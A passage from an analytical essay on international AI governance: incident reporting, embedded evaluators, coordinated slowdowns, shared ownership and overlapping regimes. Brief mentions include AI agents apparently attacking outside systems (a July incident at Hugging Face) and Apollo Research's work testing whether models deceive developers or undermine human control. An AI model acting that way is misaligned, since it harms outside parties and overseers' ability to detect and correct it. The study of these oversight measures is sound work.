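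The quickest part of the system didn't depend on states to report. Since 2007 the WHO has been able to act on public and unofficial information, which is how it heard about the outbreak in Wuhan. An AI body would need the same freedom. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible, so a 24-hour reporting deadline would not have led Washington to report it earlier.

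Countries can also be penalized for reporting honestly. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that reported an AI accident might see other countries block its companies' models, and companies would know this when deciding what to tell the government. A reporting rule would probably have to protect those who report promptly from some of the penalties. The rule would not address dangers that had not yet caused an incident.

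### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI research.

Amodei took up the idea in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that September. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating the speed of development within the industry, and finally cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

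Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that evaluators could make a slowdown easier to sustain, because an evaluator who saw a forbidden training run begin could raise the alarm months before the company released the AI model.

The first agreements to put evaluators inside an AI company are not designed to reassure a rival deciding whether to keep to a common speed. On 16 November OpenAI signed up four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training has encouraged models to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice if one tried. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger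 thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of Altman's pledge to give them the same access as employees. A report after several months may reveal that a company is badly run, but it would come too late for the rival's decision.

Coordinating the speed of development is harder. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) noted in August that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, though several AI leaders had endorsed Demis Hassabis's proposal for a body to test frontier models across the industry. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit production, so the companies would probably need the government's approval to slow down together. A pact among American developers would also let Chinese developers catch up. In February, Anthropic dropped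 its promise to stop development, even if its competitors continued, if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

Amodei answers that a responsible company near the front can lead the others to adopt its standards, because job applicants and customers start to expect them elsewhere. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that staying near the front also encourages the others to race. Both effects are plausible and fit the events of 2026, when OpenAI copied Anthropic's evaluators, at least in part, while each company kept trying to build the better model.

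### Spreading the ownership

In "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI" (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies continue to develop advanced AI under their host country's laws but sell shares to investors worldwide. The host government would promise to respect foreign shareholders' rights. Other countries would then profit if an American company succeeded, so they would have less reason to sabotage it or start a rival project. Bostrom considers this closer to how the industry already works than an international laboratory or a state project would be.

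Part of it may happen anyway. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, mentions that Anthropic has filed the paperwork to offer shares to the public and recently gave 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Bostrom's model does more to ease the fear of being left out than the fear of an accident. Shareholders usually want growth, so adding millions of them wouldn't make a company more careful. People with savings would gain much more than people without, unless governments or charities bought shares for those who couldn't afford them. Foreign owners would also have to trust the host state, which could order a company to cut off foreign users, as Washington did in June 2026, or seize the company. That trust is lowest between the United States and China, and Washington already restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies.

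### Several rules at once

If governments and companies adopted several of these schemes, they would create a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body above them. Climate policy already works roughly this way, through UN treaties, carbon markets, development banks and city networks.

The main attraction of using several institutions is that one can catch what another misses. If four schemes each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 94 per cent. But their failures might not be independent, because a US government that wanted to hide a project could mislead chip inspectors, certifiers and the incident body together. The combined chance might then be little better than 50 per cent.

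Separate schemes can also start quickly. OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators nine weeks after Altman's pledge, and the American rule on rented chips took effect three days after its release. But these 2026 measures were quick partly because they were unambitious, in that neither required a powerful rival's consent.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) weighs the same choice using the history of other international bodies. A central institution would have more authority and could discourage forum shopping, the practice of choosing whichever body has the most convenient rules. But it could also be slow and brittle, and a badly designed one might be worse than having none.

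Forum shopping would be a problem for AI. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly for lower taxes and lighter rules. Ports elsewhere responded by inspecting foreign ships, which works because a ship has to dock somewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, could move to a lenient country and still serve customers everywhere over the internet. Governments could also choose between forums. A country that disliked the conditions attached to American chips could turn to China and the World AI Cooperation Organization.

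The table shows who might notice five kinds of event under a regime complex, and who would have the power to stop them.

| Event | Who might notice | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run at a registered data centre | Chip inspectors, evaluators | The company or the host state |
| Training run on hidden chips | Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers | The host state, once it knows |
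| Secret military project | Intelligence agencies | The government running it |
| AI agents attacking outside systems | Victims, the company | The company or the host state |
| Publication of dangerous weights | Everyone | Nobody, once people have copies |

A halt doesn't always need a central authority. Within three days of the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world had grounded almost the whole fleet, each by closing its own airspace to the plane. But a training run in Texas is outside other countries' jurisdiction. They could cut off future chips or refuse to buy the finished model, but neither would stop the run in time.

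The United States or China would usually be the host state for the largest projects, so a general halt would still require both governments to order one. The registry and its inspectors would make such an order easier to carry out. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once the chips are in monitored data centres, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point.
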